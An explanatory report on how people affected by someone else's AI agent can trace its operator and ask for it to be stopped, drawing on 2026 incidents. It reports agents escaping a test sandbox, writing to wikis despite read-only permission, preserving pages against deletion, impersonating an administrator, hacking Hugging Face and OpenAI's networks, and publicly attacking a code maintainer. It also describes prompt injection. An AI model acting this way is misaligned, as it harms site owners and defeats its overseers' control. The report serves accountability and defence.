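# How outsiders can identify an AI agent's operator and ask for the agent to be stopped

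## What does an outsider need in order to halt someone else's AI agent?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions, such as browsing, posting or sending email, over many steps. Agents work for the people who start them, but much of what they do affects other people, such as the owner of a website that an agent edits or the recipient of a message that an agent writes. An outsider is an affected person who is not the agent's user, operator or developer. A stop request is an outsider's request that the operator end the agent's activity, either towards that outsider or altogether.

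There is no general channel for asking that someone else's AI agent be stopped. After a workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, industry, and standards and regulatory bodies, Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) concluded that the infrastructure to identify, track and control today's agents is still missing, and that people harmed by an untraceable agent have no recourse. They cite figures from Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, showing that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human and that requests from AI agents have grown by over 1,700%. The first figure includes ordinary crawlers and scripts, so the second is the relevant one, though it has no stated base.

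### Who controls an agent

The operator is the person or organisation that deploys an agent and can stop it. The user gives the agent its task. An agent platform is a company that runs agents for many operators or users, often behind one shared identity. The model provider is the company whose hosted language model the agent calls.

These can be four different bodies. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 widely used agents from public information, among them HubSpot's Breeze, a product with which businesses build their own agents by filling in templates. Breeze runs only on OpenAI's models. Suppose that a travel company builds a Breeze agent to help its customers, and that the agent, looking for a room for one traveller, keeps writing to a guesthouse owner who has already said no. The traveller is the user, the travel company the operator, HubSpot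 the platform and OpenAI the model provider. The guesthouse owner is the outsider, and she has no contract with any of them. (In practice Breeze agents work mostly on a company's own databases, so few strangers will ever hear from one. The division of control is common to such products, though.)

Each of these parties controls a different part of the agent. The travel company can withdraw it but cannot inspect the model. HubSpot runs the underlying system but may see only part of what its customers do with it. OpenAI could cut off the account that calls its model, but that might disable every agent on the account. It also might not keep an agent stopped if the product is less tied to one supplier, since nine of the 30 agents let their users choose among model providers.

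The user and the operator can also be the same person. Krebs on Security (2026) retells the case of Meta's director of AI safety, who had installed OpenClaw, an agent program that people run on their own computers, and watched it start mass-deleting her inbox. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the machine.

### An unknown client on a small wiki

A volunteer who runs a small wiki about her town's history might find an unknown program making 40 edits a minute. If undoing an edit takes her ten seconds, she can undo only six in that time. Fortune (2026) reported a similar case, in which OpenAI's agents used a largely dormant German programming wiki as a message board for about two months in 2026. The wiki's moderator spent part of every evening for six weeks deleting pages one by one, according to Business Today (2026).

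The volunteer can learn about the client from the requests it sends over HTTP, the web's protocol. To read a page or save an edit, a client sends the server a short message containing the page's address, the requested action, and headers, which are labelled lines of further information. One header holds the user agent string, which is meant to identify the client. Whoever writes the client chooses this text and can copy another client's.

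Each request also comes from an IP address, the number to which the server sends its reply. An IP address is harder to fake, because a client that gives a false one never receives the reply. But it identifies only a network connection. The address may belong to a home router, a cloud machine that somebody else will rent tomorrow, or a proxy that forwards traffic for many people.

A pair of cryptographic keys can give better proof. The owner keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign a message. The owner publishes the public key, which anyone can use to check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. An impostor who copies the public key cannot use it to make new signatures. Agents can sign their web requests this way, but of the 30 agents in the index, only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent did so at the end of 2025.

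### Blocking, asking the agent, asking the operator

Blocking means refusing the client's requests at one's own site. The volunteer can do this without permission and it takes effect at once, so it is the sensible first step. For many site owners it will be enough.

Blocking an agent leaves it running, however. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *IDs for AI Systems* that when a service revokes an agent's access token or blocks its IP address, the agent can still use other services. An agent blocked from one wiki can move on to edit another. A block may also fail on the site that imposes it. Tech Policy Press describes the contest between sites and scrapers as whack-a-mole, in which site owners update their blocklists while scrapers change their names and spread across proxies. A rule broad enough to catch a disguised agent will also catch people. Six of the 30 agents in the index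 use user agent strings like those of the Chrome browser and connect from residential or local addresses, so their traffic resembles that of a human reader. Someone who receives unwanted messages is in much the same position, since a mail filter hides the messages from one recipient but doesn't stop them from reaching others.

The volunteer could also address the agent by putting the notice "Please stop editing this wiki" on a page that it is likely to load. This takes her a minute and may sometimes work, but the large model providers train their models not to follow instructions in such text. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority, with OpenAI's own rules first, then the instructions of developers and users, then default guidelines, and finally a class labelled "No Authority", which includes quoted text and the output of tools. A web page that an agent fetches with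 a browsing tool counts as tool output, so the model should ignore any instruction in it unless someone higher in the ranking has delegated authority to that page.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* reaches a similar result in a different way. It separates principals, whose instructions Claude should give weight to, from everyone else, and it directs Claude to treat instructions in documents, search results and emails as information rather than commands. Anthropic does want Claude to consider the interests of people who are not its principals, so Claude may weigh a distressed wiki owner's notice and leave, but it is not instructed to obey. Anthropic also wants Claude to comply with a genuine request from Anthropic to pause, but to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic, so an outsider is unlikely to stop Claude by claiming to be Anthropic.

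Agents are built to resist outsiders' instructions because attackers hide instructions in web pages, hoping a visiting agent will follow them. This technique is called prompt injection. OpenAI, in its account of how it designs agents to resist it, says the danger comes from combining untrusted outside content with an action such as sending information to a third party. Attackers could easily steal from the user of an agent that obeyed web pages, and they could easily sabotage an agent that stopped whenever a page told it to. The defence against these attacks therefore also works against an outsider who has a legitimate reason to ask the agent to stop.

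The notice may still fail even if the model is disposed to be considerate. The agent may never load the page it is on. The volunteer does not know which model the agent uses, and the policies of OpenAI and Anthropic do not cover models from other developers. Both companies also concede that their models do not always behave as the documents intend. Even if the agent ends one run, the schedule or script that started it can start another. The so-called Claude killswitch that a Wikipedia editor tried on an unapproved editing agent, as reported by Gizmodo, also relied on the agent to comply.

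An outsider can ask the operator to end the program, withdraw its passwords and access tokens, or delete the schedule that launches it. None of these steps depends on how the model responds to a request. In the OpenClaw case, control of the computer was what mattered. Most AI safety research instead intervenes on the AI system itself to shape its behaviour, according to *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025).

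The idea of identifying agents so that someone can be told when one malfunctions dates from research proposals in 2024. *IDs for AI Systems* describes services using the ID of an agent that disrupts them to notify its deployer (an operator or a platform), which may then shut the agent down. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes a regulator using an identifier in the same way after reports of a scam.

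A stop request is slower than a block, so the volunteer will want both. It works only if she can learn who the operator is, and even then the operator may ignore her or refuse. In the worst case there is no one to ask. Hadfield and colleagues raise the possibility of AI systems without a human principal that try to run themselves on poorly monitored machines.

### Six steps to a stopped agent

For the volunteer's request to end the edits, six things have to happen, roughly in this order.

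1. **She recognises that an agent is acting.** Forty edits a minute rule out a person typing. They do not rule out a simple script with no language model in it, though for her purposes the difference is small, since a script has an operator too. A slow agent that looks like a Chrome user is much harder to spot, and 21 of the 30 agents in the index have no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI.

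2. **She attributes the agent to an operator.** The IP address may lead only to a cloud company, and the user agent string to a name that anyone could have typed. Seven of the 30 agents publish both a stable string and the range of addresses they use, so that a site owner can compare the two. Even then she may have found only the platform, with the operator somewhere among its customers.

3. **She finds a contact.** A company's name is not yet an address, and a sales inbox or a support form for paying customers may lead to nobody who can stop anything.

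4. **The operator accepts the request as genuine.** The volunteer must show that she speaks for the wiki and that the edits came from this operator's agent. Operators have reason to be careful, because a rival could use false complaints to shut down a competitor's agents. The agent's apparent identity may be false as well. Chan and colleagues warn in *IDs for AI Systems* that if others can forge an identifier, an attacker's agent can pass itself off as somebody else's, and the blame then falls on an innocent user.

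5. **The operator finds the running agent.** A hobbyist with one agent on one computer has nothing to look for. A platform that runs thousands of agents behind one shared identity needs something to tell them apart: exact times, the pages edited, or best of all an agent identifier, which is a label that distinguishes one running agent from the others.

6. **The operator stops the agent and confirms it.** Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. For four that act autonomously, Breeze among them, they found none. On some enterprise platforms the only choice is to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment, and an operator will be slower to do that for a stranger. If the agent has started other agents to do parts of its work, those have to stop too. The confirmation matters because silence is ambiguous. When the edits on the German wiki fell to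 zero on 22 June, the programmer Simon Willison could only presume that OpenAI had shut its agents down, and a last flurry followed on 1 and 2 July.

Most of the steps need what the previous step produced. A guesthouse owner who cannot tell that the travel company sent the messages cannot use its complaints desk, however good it is. A verified signature doesn't help if the signer publishes no address, and a sympathetic reply changes nothing if the person who writes it cannot pick out the agent among thousands. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each of the six steps succeeded 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole request would succeed about 53% of the time (0.9⁶). At 70% per step, it would succeed about 12% of the time. Real steps are not independent, and that can help. A signature that reliably identifies the sender also makes the complaint easier to believe, and an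 operator with only one agent can skip the search.

Naming the wrong operator can also do more damage than finding none. If the volunteer complains to the wrong operator and is believed, that operator stops an agent that wasn't making the edits, and the edits continue. She also may not find out why her complaint failed. Perhaps nobody read it, somebody read it and didn't believe it, or an engineer searched the logs and found nothing. In each case, she sees only that the list of recent changes is still growing by 40 lines a minute.

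## What happened when sites could not tell whose agent they faced?

DseWiki, the German programming wiki that OpenAI's agents used as a message board, is the real case closest to the volunteer's. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June 2026, or an average of more than one a minute.

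Two other incidents in 2026 were similar. In February an agent published a blog post attacking a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, after he turned down its code. In July agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The victims ranged from a hobbyist to a company that could investigate an intrusion, but none learned from their own evidence who was running the agents.

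### What the wiki's moderator could see

The agents made their first test edits on another wiki on 11 May and reached DseWiki on 24 May, according to a timeline in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026), which was drawn from the researchers' report. A moderator noticed on 2 June and deleted the pages as spam. Two weeks later the volume rose sharply. By 19 June the agents had detected the deletions and were making backup copies that would survive them.

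The edits had nothing to do with the wiki's subject, so the moderator had no dispute to settle with anyone. Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, quotes the researchers as explaining that the agents had a task that involved web research, with permission to read but not to write. The agents found a way to write anyway and used the wiki mainly to help one another with the task, leaving pages of answers. Willison infers from the messages that the task had a time limit, which would make other agents' answers useful.

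Seetharaman and Satter broke the news on 4 September in the Reuters story *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. They reported that the users who signed the pages called themselves agents. About half had names that suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26".

A name like that is a good reason to write to OpenAI, but it proves no more than a user agent string does, because anyone who could edit the wiki could have signed the same way. Even an honest agent may misidentify itself, since a language model wrote the name and nobody checked it. The other half of the names didn't point to OpenAI.

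The names were not much use for blocking either. The agents posted 18,000 messages under 3,700 names over six weeks, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). That is fewer than five messages per name, so a moderator who banned a name would often have banned one that the agents had already dropped. (The published totals vary, partly because some count posts and others edits. Seetharaman and Satter give more than 15,000 edits.)

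The IP addresses were more consistent. About 98.5% of the nearly 17,000 edits the researchers identified came from Microsoft Azure, according to ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. But many customers besides OpenAI rent machines there. Microsoft could work out which customer held an address at a given minute, but the moderator could only have complained to Microsoft through the contact that network owners publish for abuse reports.

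The researchers also observed OpenAI employees visiting the site repeatedly after the episode, which they thought strongly suggested a link between the company and the agents. Seetharaman and Satter don't explain how the researchers recognised the visitors. If the researchers identified them correctly, the visits are hard to explain innocently, because hardly anyone had a reason to read a dormant German wiki before the story broke.

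This is a good circumstantial case, because a hoaxer would have had to rent Microsoft's machines, invent thousands of names and fill thousands of pages with work on obscure technical questions, all to fool one moderator. But someone had to assemble the evidence, and a moderator who is deleting spam has little reason to do that.

### How the wiki's agents got an owner

Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and her colleagues assembled the evidence, though they had no connection to the wiki. They had started looking for stray AI agents after the attack on Hugging Face. They asked a language model, Kimi K3, what kinds of software might let a visitor with read access leave text behind, and Willison reports that early wikis were among its suggestions. They found the activity on DseWiki in late August. By then the moderator had deleted many of the pages. The researchers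 rebuilt them from the wiki's edit history, as SiliconANGLE reported, but could not have done so after a more thorough clean-up.

OpenAI first replied that it could not respond meaningfully to a report it had not seen. Reuters and the researchers had both declined to show it the report before publication. A day later, on 5 September, the company acknowledged on X that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges agents’ misuse of German wiki* (2026). It also promised a framework for reporting such incidents.

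Nolan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki* that OpenAI did not say what it had known about the wiki, or when. Two people familiar with the matter had told Seetharaman and Satter that company officials learned of it weeks before the story appeared. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki, but would not give the date of the report. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office within 15 days, and the most serious within two.

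That rule does not include the site owner among the people to notify. Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer in Austria, provides hosting and software for DseWiki and five other affected wikis. Five days after the story broke, he told Satter and Seetharaman, for *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, that OpenAI had not contacted him.

OpenAI's acknowledgement came 95 days after the moderator's first clean-up and 65 days after the last edits, so the identification came too late to help stop them. There is no sign that the moderator ever sent OpenAI a stop request, although the usernames would have justified one and there were still agents to stop for a month after 2 June. The company's records of the Hugging Face affair give some reason to doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have acted on such a request.

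### The same traces on other sites

After the researchers published what they found on DseWiki, other people could search for the same material elsewhere. Satter and Seetharaman reviewed the findings of six investigators or groups on 9 September. Many of them had matched strings of data from the German wiki to identical strings left on other sites around the same time. They also matched usernames and looked for the same obscure questions, such as how common cancer is in Iowa. Some traced the activity to Azure addresses.

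Every investigator the reporters spoke to put the number of further sites above ten. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18, and Von Arx's group counted 23 with credible finds. Reuters could not check every claim, and Von Arx warned that all the estimates were incomplete.

This kind of matching is better evidence than a username. Anyone can imitate the agents' habits now that the researchers have published them, but a page dated by its history to May or June could hardly have been copied from material published in September. However, matching shows only that the same group of agents visited two sites. It points to OpenAI only because somebody had already connected one of those sites to OpenAI. It also finds only agents that leave text in public.

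Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes Swarmchasers, a volunteer group on the chat service Discord that had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites by 10 September. Its members could read what the agents had posted on most of the new sites but could not say which company had run the agents. Much of the material lacked independent confirmation.

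The owners of these sites may not have noticed anything. One site was a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher in Massachusetts set up in 2008. Agents made close to 30 edits there between May and July, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*. That is about five edits a fortnight. Others were the personal sites of two Polish tech workers and a hobbyist site about text editors. Satter and Seetharaman of Reuters wrote to the owners of these small sites, and none replied. An operator that wants to warn a site owner may also fail to reach them.

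One of the finds shows how a site owner could blame the wrong person for an agent's actions. Kenneth DeGraff, a software developer and former congressional aide, found that agents had collected API keys that people had left exposed on the web. An API key is a code that lets a program use an online service under somebody's account. The agents used the keys to fetch public crime statistics from a site run by the FBI. Nolan quotes the researchers as saying that the agents only got around the site's restrictions on bots and did not break into a private database. Because a key identifies the person who registered it, a site owner who looked up the account behind these requests would have found someone who had only been careless with a key and could not have stopped the agents.

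OpenAI can search its agents' logs for the organisations they affected. It had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September, according to Zahn in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*. The company sends a notice when a model has bypassed an organisation's security controls without authorisation or affected the availability of its services. One of its categories is "agent spam", meaning posts on other people's websites. A notice does not mean that the agents saw private data. OpenAI is searching about 50 petabytes of records to find these cases, which costs more than half a million dollars a day.

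An operator can identify its own agents' victims after the fact, but even with its resources this is slow. In June, OpenAI's models accessed the websites of four Australian government bodies in ways the company says were not authorised. OpenAI found the activity during a review in mid-August and told the four bodies between 10 and 24 September, roughly four to six weeks after finding it and about three months after it happened.

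A large site may do better by watching for agents itself. On 5 October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that agents it attributes to OpenAI had edited its wikis, attacked a note-taking tool it hosts for its community and burdened its servers with millions of requests. Januschewsky (2026), in *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia*, emphasises that the foundation discovered this itself, not through OpenAI. Few of the sites on the volunteers' lists have nearly as many staff as the foundation.

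### Hugging Face and OpenAI investigate the same attack

Hugging Face was much better placed than a dormant wiki to handle an attack, but the one it suffered was much worse. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents were taking a test of their hacking skills inside an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. They got out and broke into Hugging Face because they reasoned that it might hold solutions to their tasks. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

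The dates below come from that report and from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), except for the 17 July enquiry, which comes from Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

| Date in July 2026 | At Hugging Face | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | | Agents in a test gain access to the internet |
| 10 | Agents obtain login credentials of its users | The tests continue |
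| 11–13 | Agents break into its production systems | The tests continue |
| 16 | The company discloses an intrusion | |
| 17 | OpenAI gets in touch | Staff ask, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 | | An alert flags suspicious activity on OpenAI's own systems, and staff begin stopping test runs |
| 20 | The company learns whose agents they were | Investigators connect their findings with the intrusion |
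| 21 | | OpenAI discloses its part publicly |

On 17 July, Hugging Face and OpenAI were already in contact about an intrusion at Hugging Face, but neither knew that OpenAI's agents were behind it. Hugging Face had not identified the intruder. OpenAI had the agents' logs but had not connected them with the intrusion, so its staff asked about it as any worried customer would.

The evidence on Hugging Face's side pointed to other victims of the agents. The agents had got in with credentials that belonged to Hugging Face users, including 14 that one agent had found in a public dataset. The day before, an agent had taken control of an application run by a customer of another cloud company, Modal, which gave it a base for later attacks. Any traffic that the agents relayed through that application would have appeared to come from Modal's customer.

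OpenAI found the connection because the agents had attacked its systems too. From 13 to 19 July they worked their way into the company's internal networks, until a security alert flagged unusual activity involving credentials. Investigators followed up the alert and found Hugging Face credentials. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials, and on 20 July they concluded that the two companies were looking at the same attack. That was four days after Hugging Face's disclosure and nine days after the agents first got into its production systems.

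If the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone after 13 July, they would not have triggered the 19 July alert, and Hugging Face might have waited much longer for an answer. OpenAI has not publicly reported a similar alert about the DseWiki agents. I think this explains more of the difference between four days and three months than the two sites' resources do.

Hugging Face could not have asked OpenAI to stop the agents before 20 July, because it did not know that OpenAI was operating them. By the time it found out, OpenAI had begun stopping the runs for its own reasons. Even an earlier warning might not have led OpenAI to stop them. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious network activity in its research environment. Staff traced it to agents that were taking the same hacking test and using an internal service as an improvised message board.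 The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

In late May, another OpenAI team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp that the message board existed or why it mattered. These agents were different from the ones on DseWiki, but an email from a German wiki moderator in June would have reached a company whose staff were seeing similar behaviour and letting it continue.

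### The maintainer who asked the operator to come forward

Maintainer Scott Shambaugh described the matplotlib case on his blog. An AI agent had submitted code under the account name MJ Rathbun on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Shambaugh closed the contribution because the project requires a human behind new code. The agent then published a blog post that named him and accused him of gatekeeping and prejudice.

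Shambaugh could easily tell that he was dealing with an agent. He could read everything it had published and write to it, but he had no way to reach the person who had started it. The agent responded to him with an apology in a later post but went on submitting code to other projects. It ran on OpenClaw, and Shambaugh pointed out that no central company can shut such agents down. GitHub could have suspended the account, but the agent could still have kept running.

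Instead, he publicly asked whoever had deployed the agent to get in touch, anonymously if they preferred, and to tell him which model it used and what instructions it had. He did not ask them to stop the agent, though he could have done so in the same appeal.

The operator wrote to Shambaugh anonymously later that month. They described the agent as a social experiment in contributing to scientific software, and said they had switched between models from several providers so that no one company saw everything the agent did. This would also make it harder to trace an agent by planting distinctive text for a provider to find in its logs, since each provider would have only part of the record. The operator did not explain why they had kept the agent running for six days after its attack on him.

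An appeal of this kind is free and needs no technical evidence, but it works only if the operator reads it and chooses to answer. Shambaugh's story spread widely among programmers, and his offer of anonymity made it safe to answer. The same appeal on a wiki that gets two edits a year would probably have gone unread.

### Where each case broke down

All three cases failed at the second step, attribution, so they tested the later steps little or not at all and don't show that those steps work. OpenAI did find and stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but it was responding to its own alarm, not to an outsider's complaint.

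| Step | DseWiki | Hugging Face | matplotlib |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Recognise an agent | Unclear: the moderator treated the edits as spam | Hugging Face detected the intrusion | Succeeded at once |
| 2. Attribute it to an operator | **Failed** for the moderator; researchers made the link after about three months | **Failed** for the victim; OpenAI made the link four days after the disclosure | **Failed**: the operator came forward but stayed anonymous |
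| 3. Find a contact | Not tried, as far as anyone has reported | Not the obstacle: the companies were in contact by 17 July | **Failed**: a public appeal had to serve instead |
| 4. Have the request accepted as genuine | Not tested | Not tested: OpenAI relied on its own evidence | Not tested: he had asked for information |
| 5. Find the running agent | Not tested | OpenAI found the runs after its own alert | Not an obstacle for an operator who knew the agent |
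| 6. Stop it and confirm | **No confirmation**: the edits ceased without notice to the wiki | OpenAI began stopping runs on 19 July and informed Hugging Face the next day | **Late**: the operator kept the agent running for six days |

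## What do a declared user agent and older contact conventions tell a site owner?

OpenAI could have spared the DseWiki moderator most of the detective work by putting a name and an email address in every request its agents sent. HTTP has had a header for each since the 1990s. Neither header needs any cryptography, so an operator or an impostor can fill them in with almost no effort.

### A name and an email address in every request

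A robot's name goes in the User-Agent header. Under RFC 9110, the current HTTP specification, the header contains a product name, optionally followed by a version number and a comment in brackets. (RFCs are the numbered documents in which the Internet Engineering Task Force, or IETF, publishes internet standards and advice.) Robot operators often use the comment to link to a page about the robot.

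The From header gives a contact email address. The HTTP/1.0 specification of 1996, reproduced in Connected's *10.8 From*, advised robots' owners to include the header so that a site could contact the person responsible. Hearth points out in *Send a From Header When You Crawl* that RFC 9110 keeps this advice as a "SHOULD", which in IETF documents means that programmers need a good reason not to follow it. But browsers should send the header only if the user has set it up, since it would give the user's email address to every site.

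A well-formed request to the volunteer's wiki might look like this:

```
GET /wiki/Old_Mill HTTP/1.1
Host: townhistory.example
User-Agent: ExampleBot/2.1 (+example.com/bot)
From: bot-team@example.com
```

The volunteer could learn from these lines what the robot is called and whom to write to, but she would have to look for them. A wiki's list of recent changes typically shows usernames or IP addresses, not headers. The usual log formats of web servers include the user agent string but not the From header, so she might have to change the server's settings, which she often can't do on shared hosting. That may be one reason few operators send the header. Hearth still does, and has made it compulsory in a code library he uses for several projects, but http.dev, a reference site on HTTP, describes the practice as "largely retired".

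Anyone can send the same two lines. With curl, a free program for making web requests, it takes one command:

```
curl -A "ExampleBot/2.1 (+example.com/bot)" -H "From: bot-team@example.com" townhistory.example
```

The volunteer cannot tell the copy from the original by the text alone. If she complains to the bot team about 40 edits a minute and they deny making them, they may be right. Something similar happened on DseWiki, where the agents registered an account with almost the same username as an administrator's and posed as him in some entries, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI-KI umging Kontrollen über deutschsprachiges Wiki*.

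An unverified declaration is still useful because it gives the site owner someone to ask. The team that runs the named bot can search its logs for requests to her wiki at the times she gives. If it finds none, she has lost a day or two, and the team knows that somebody may be using its name.

### Checking the name against the IP address

An impostor can copy ExampleBot's name but cannot easily receive replies at ExampleBot's IP addresses. Some operators therefore publish the addresses their agents connect from, usually as ranges. Suppose ExampleBot's operator publishes the range 192.0.2.0/24, which covers 192.0.2.0 to 192.0.2.255. A request in ExampleBot's name from 192.0.2.77 almost certainly comes from ExampleBot's network. If the request comes from 203.0.113.9, either somebody has copied the name or the list is out of date.

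Where an operator publishes no list, the domain name system (DNS) may offer a substitute. DNS mostly turns names into IP addresses, but it also holds reverse records, which turn an IP address into a name. O'Reilly's *Robot Etiquette*, an older guide for people who run robots, recommends using a machine with such a record so that a site's administrator can identify the organisation behind it. The check takes three steps:

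1. Look up the name for the IP address in the log. Suppose that it is crawler-7.example.com.
2. Check that the name belongs to the operator's domain, here example.com.
3. Look up the IP address for that name, and check that it is the one in the log.

The third step is necessary because whoever controls an IP address can put any name in its reverse record. An impostor could name his own address crawler-7.example.com, but only the owner of example.com can make that name resolve to the impostor's address.

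Checking a declared name against the operator's published IP range still works, even though agents that hide can disguise where they connect from. In Help Net Security's *AI agent detection signals that still work when agents look human*, Zohaib Ahmed, chief executive of Resemble AI, says that IP and location data are already easy to spoof or hide and will be useless as a signal within six months. He is discussing how to tell agents from people, and there he has a point, since an agent can connect through a proxy in somebody's home. But a home proxy doesn't give the agent an address in ExampleBot's published range.

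A bigger problem is that a match in that check may identify only a platform whose customers share its addresses. The volunteer learns even less from a mismatch, which shows that the name is probably false but not who used it.

Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026) observe in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* that some bots' owners rely on user agent strings, others on IP lists stored on a file server, and others on a page of documentation. This variety makes it hard for a site owner to find out what a bot is for or how to contact its owner.

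### What a site owner can ask for in robots.txt

Once the volunteer has a robot's name, she can address rules to it in robots.txt, a text file at the top level of her site. Robots' authors have used the format since 1994, and the IETF standardised it as RFC 9309 in 2022. She might publish this:

```
User-agent: ExampleBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /edit/
```

The first two lines are a request that ExampleBot stay away from the whole site. The other two are a request that all other robots stay away from addresses beginning with /edit/. A compliant robot fetches the file before other pages, finds the rules for its name, and skips the addresses listed there. It may use a stored copy for up to 24 hours, so a new rule can take a day to work.

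The volunteer can name robots and addresses in this file, but she cannot use it to ask for a run to end or for somebody to write back. At most, the agent's software reads the file, so the operator may never learn that the site has turned the agent away. Even if the agent complies fully, the result is no better for her than blocking it.

Compliance with robots.txt is also voluntary, as Calvano points out in *AI Bots and Robots.txt* (2025). He found the file on about 12.2 million sites, or 94% of those in a large monthly survey of the web. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* reports that 13.26% of AI bots' requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, about four times the share in an earlier period. TollBit sells a paywall for AI bots, so it benefits from alarming figures. But it can count only the bots it recognises, and disguised bots seem less likely than declared ones to follow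 the rules, so the true share may be higher.

Some companies argue that robots.txt does not apply to their agents. The standard that defines it, RFC 9309, is for crawlers, the programs that go from page to page collecting content. Staufer and colleagues report that Perplexity, which makes the browser agent Comet, maintains that an AI assistant fetching a page for a user works just like a human assistant and may therefore ignore robots.txt. The argument has some merit, since nobody expects a person's browser to consult the file, but it fits an agent reading one page for one person much better than an agent making 40 edits a minute.

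According to Centrum.cz's *AI Agenti od OpenAI řádili na německé wiki*, DseWiki ran on an old system called ProWiki, which accepted edits by a route that OpenAI's technical restrictions on writing did not cover. A line in robots.txt would have been a weaker obstacle than those restrictions, which had already failed.

### From an IP address to an abuse desk

If the program on the volunteer's wiki declares nothing, she still has its IP address. Five regional registries allocate blocks of IP addresses and keep public records of who holds them. She can use a free lookup service to find the holder's name, the block's range and usually an email address for reporting abuse.

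If the site owner's visitor is like those on DseWiki, the lookup identifies Microsoft rather than the customer renting the machine. A reverse DNS lookup is unlikely to help, because a rented machine often has no reverse record, or only a name the cloud company generated from the IP address.

So she writes to the abuse desk. Its staff cannot change the agent's instructions, but they can forward her complaint to the customer or suspend the machine. Cloud addresses change hands quickly, so her message should give the exact times of several edits, with the time zone, along with the IP address and the pages affected. It should also ask that the customer stop the program from editing her wiki. She shouldn't expect to learn the customer's name, since cloud companies generally do not disclose it to strangers, and she may not get a reply.

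Forwarding can get a complaint to the operator even when the volunteer doesn't know who the operator is. If the DseWiki moderator had complained to Microsoft in June, and Microsoft had passed the complaint on to its customer, OpenAI could have received it three months before anyone publicly connected the company with the wiki. The complaint might still not have reached someone there who could stop the agents.

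### Contacts that belong to a domain

If the volunteer has a domain name, perhaps from a user agent string, she can email a standard mailbox there. RFC 2142, published in 1997, reserves abuse@ for complaints about a domain's users and security@ for security problems. Emailing one takes a minute, but it works only if the company has set up the mailbox and somebody reads it.

Some companies also publish a contact in security.txt, a file in a fixed place on their website. Under RFC 9116, the file must contain an expiry date and at least one means of contact, which can be an email address, a telephone number or a web page. The file is meant for researchers reporting security flaws, so a security team might reasonably turn away a complaint about unwanted wiki edits. The volunteer has a better case if the agent got around her access controls, and a security team is more likely than sales staff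 to know who can stop an agent. Staufer and colleagues found a bug bounty or other vulnerability-reporting programme for 18 of the 30 agents they studied.

A convention from internet measurement comes closer to what she needs. Researchers who study the internet send small unsolicited messages, called probes, to other people's machines, and these sometimes set off alarms. *Attribution of Internet Probes* (RFC 9511, by Vyncke, Donnet and Iurman) proposes that the researchers publish a file called probing.txt with a contact, an expiry date, their preferred languages and a one-line description of the measurement.

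The recipient finds probing.txt through the probe's IP address. If the address has a reverse DNS name, such as example.net, the recipient looks for the file in a fixed place on that site. Otherwise, the recipient tries to fetch it from the IP address itself. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre does something similar when it scans for vulnerable systems. Its reverse DNS records contain the address of a web page that explains the scans.

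Researchers can also put a link to the file, an email address or a telephone number inside the probe. This has the same weakness as the From header. Vyncke and colleagues warn that an attacker could insert someone else's details, so that an innocent person is blamed and receives the complaints. They advise recipients to ignore the information if they cannot confirm it. If a researcher uses both methods, recipients can confirm it more easily by comparing the link in the probe with the result of the reverse lookup.

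An operator that runs agents from its own IP addresses could copy this scheme without waiting for a new standard. The scheme suits rented machines less well. RFC 9511 lists situations in which the lookup may be impossible, including when addresses change, when many machines share one address, and when the sender does not own the address. Agents in a rented cloud can easily meet all of these conditions. RFC 9511 is also only informational and covers measurement probes, so it does not oblige operators of AI agents to do anything.

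### What a DKIM signature shows about an email

The recipient of an agent's email often starts with better evidence than a site owner, because the large mail services sign outgoing messages. They use DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), which the IETF defines in RFC 6376. The sending server signs the body and selected headers, then attaches the signature and the name of the domain responsible for the message. The receiving server checks the signature against a public key that the domain's owner publishes in DNS. A valid signature shows that a server with the domain's private key signed the message and that nobody has altered the signed parts since.

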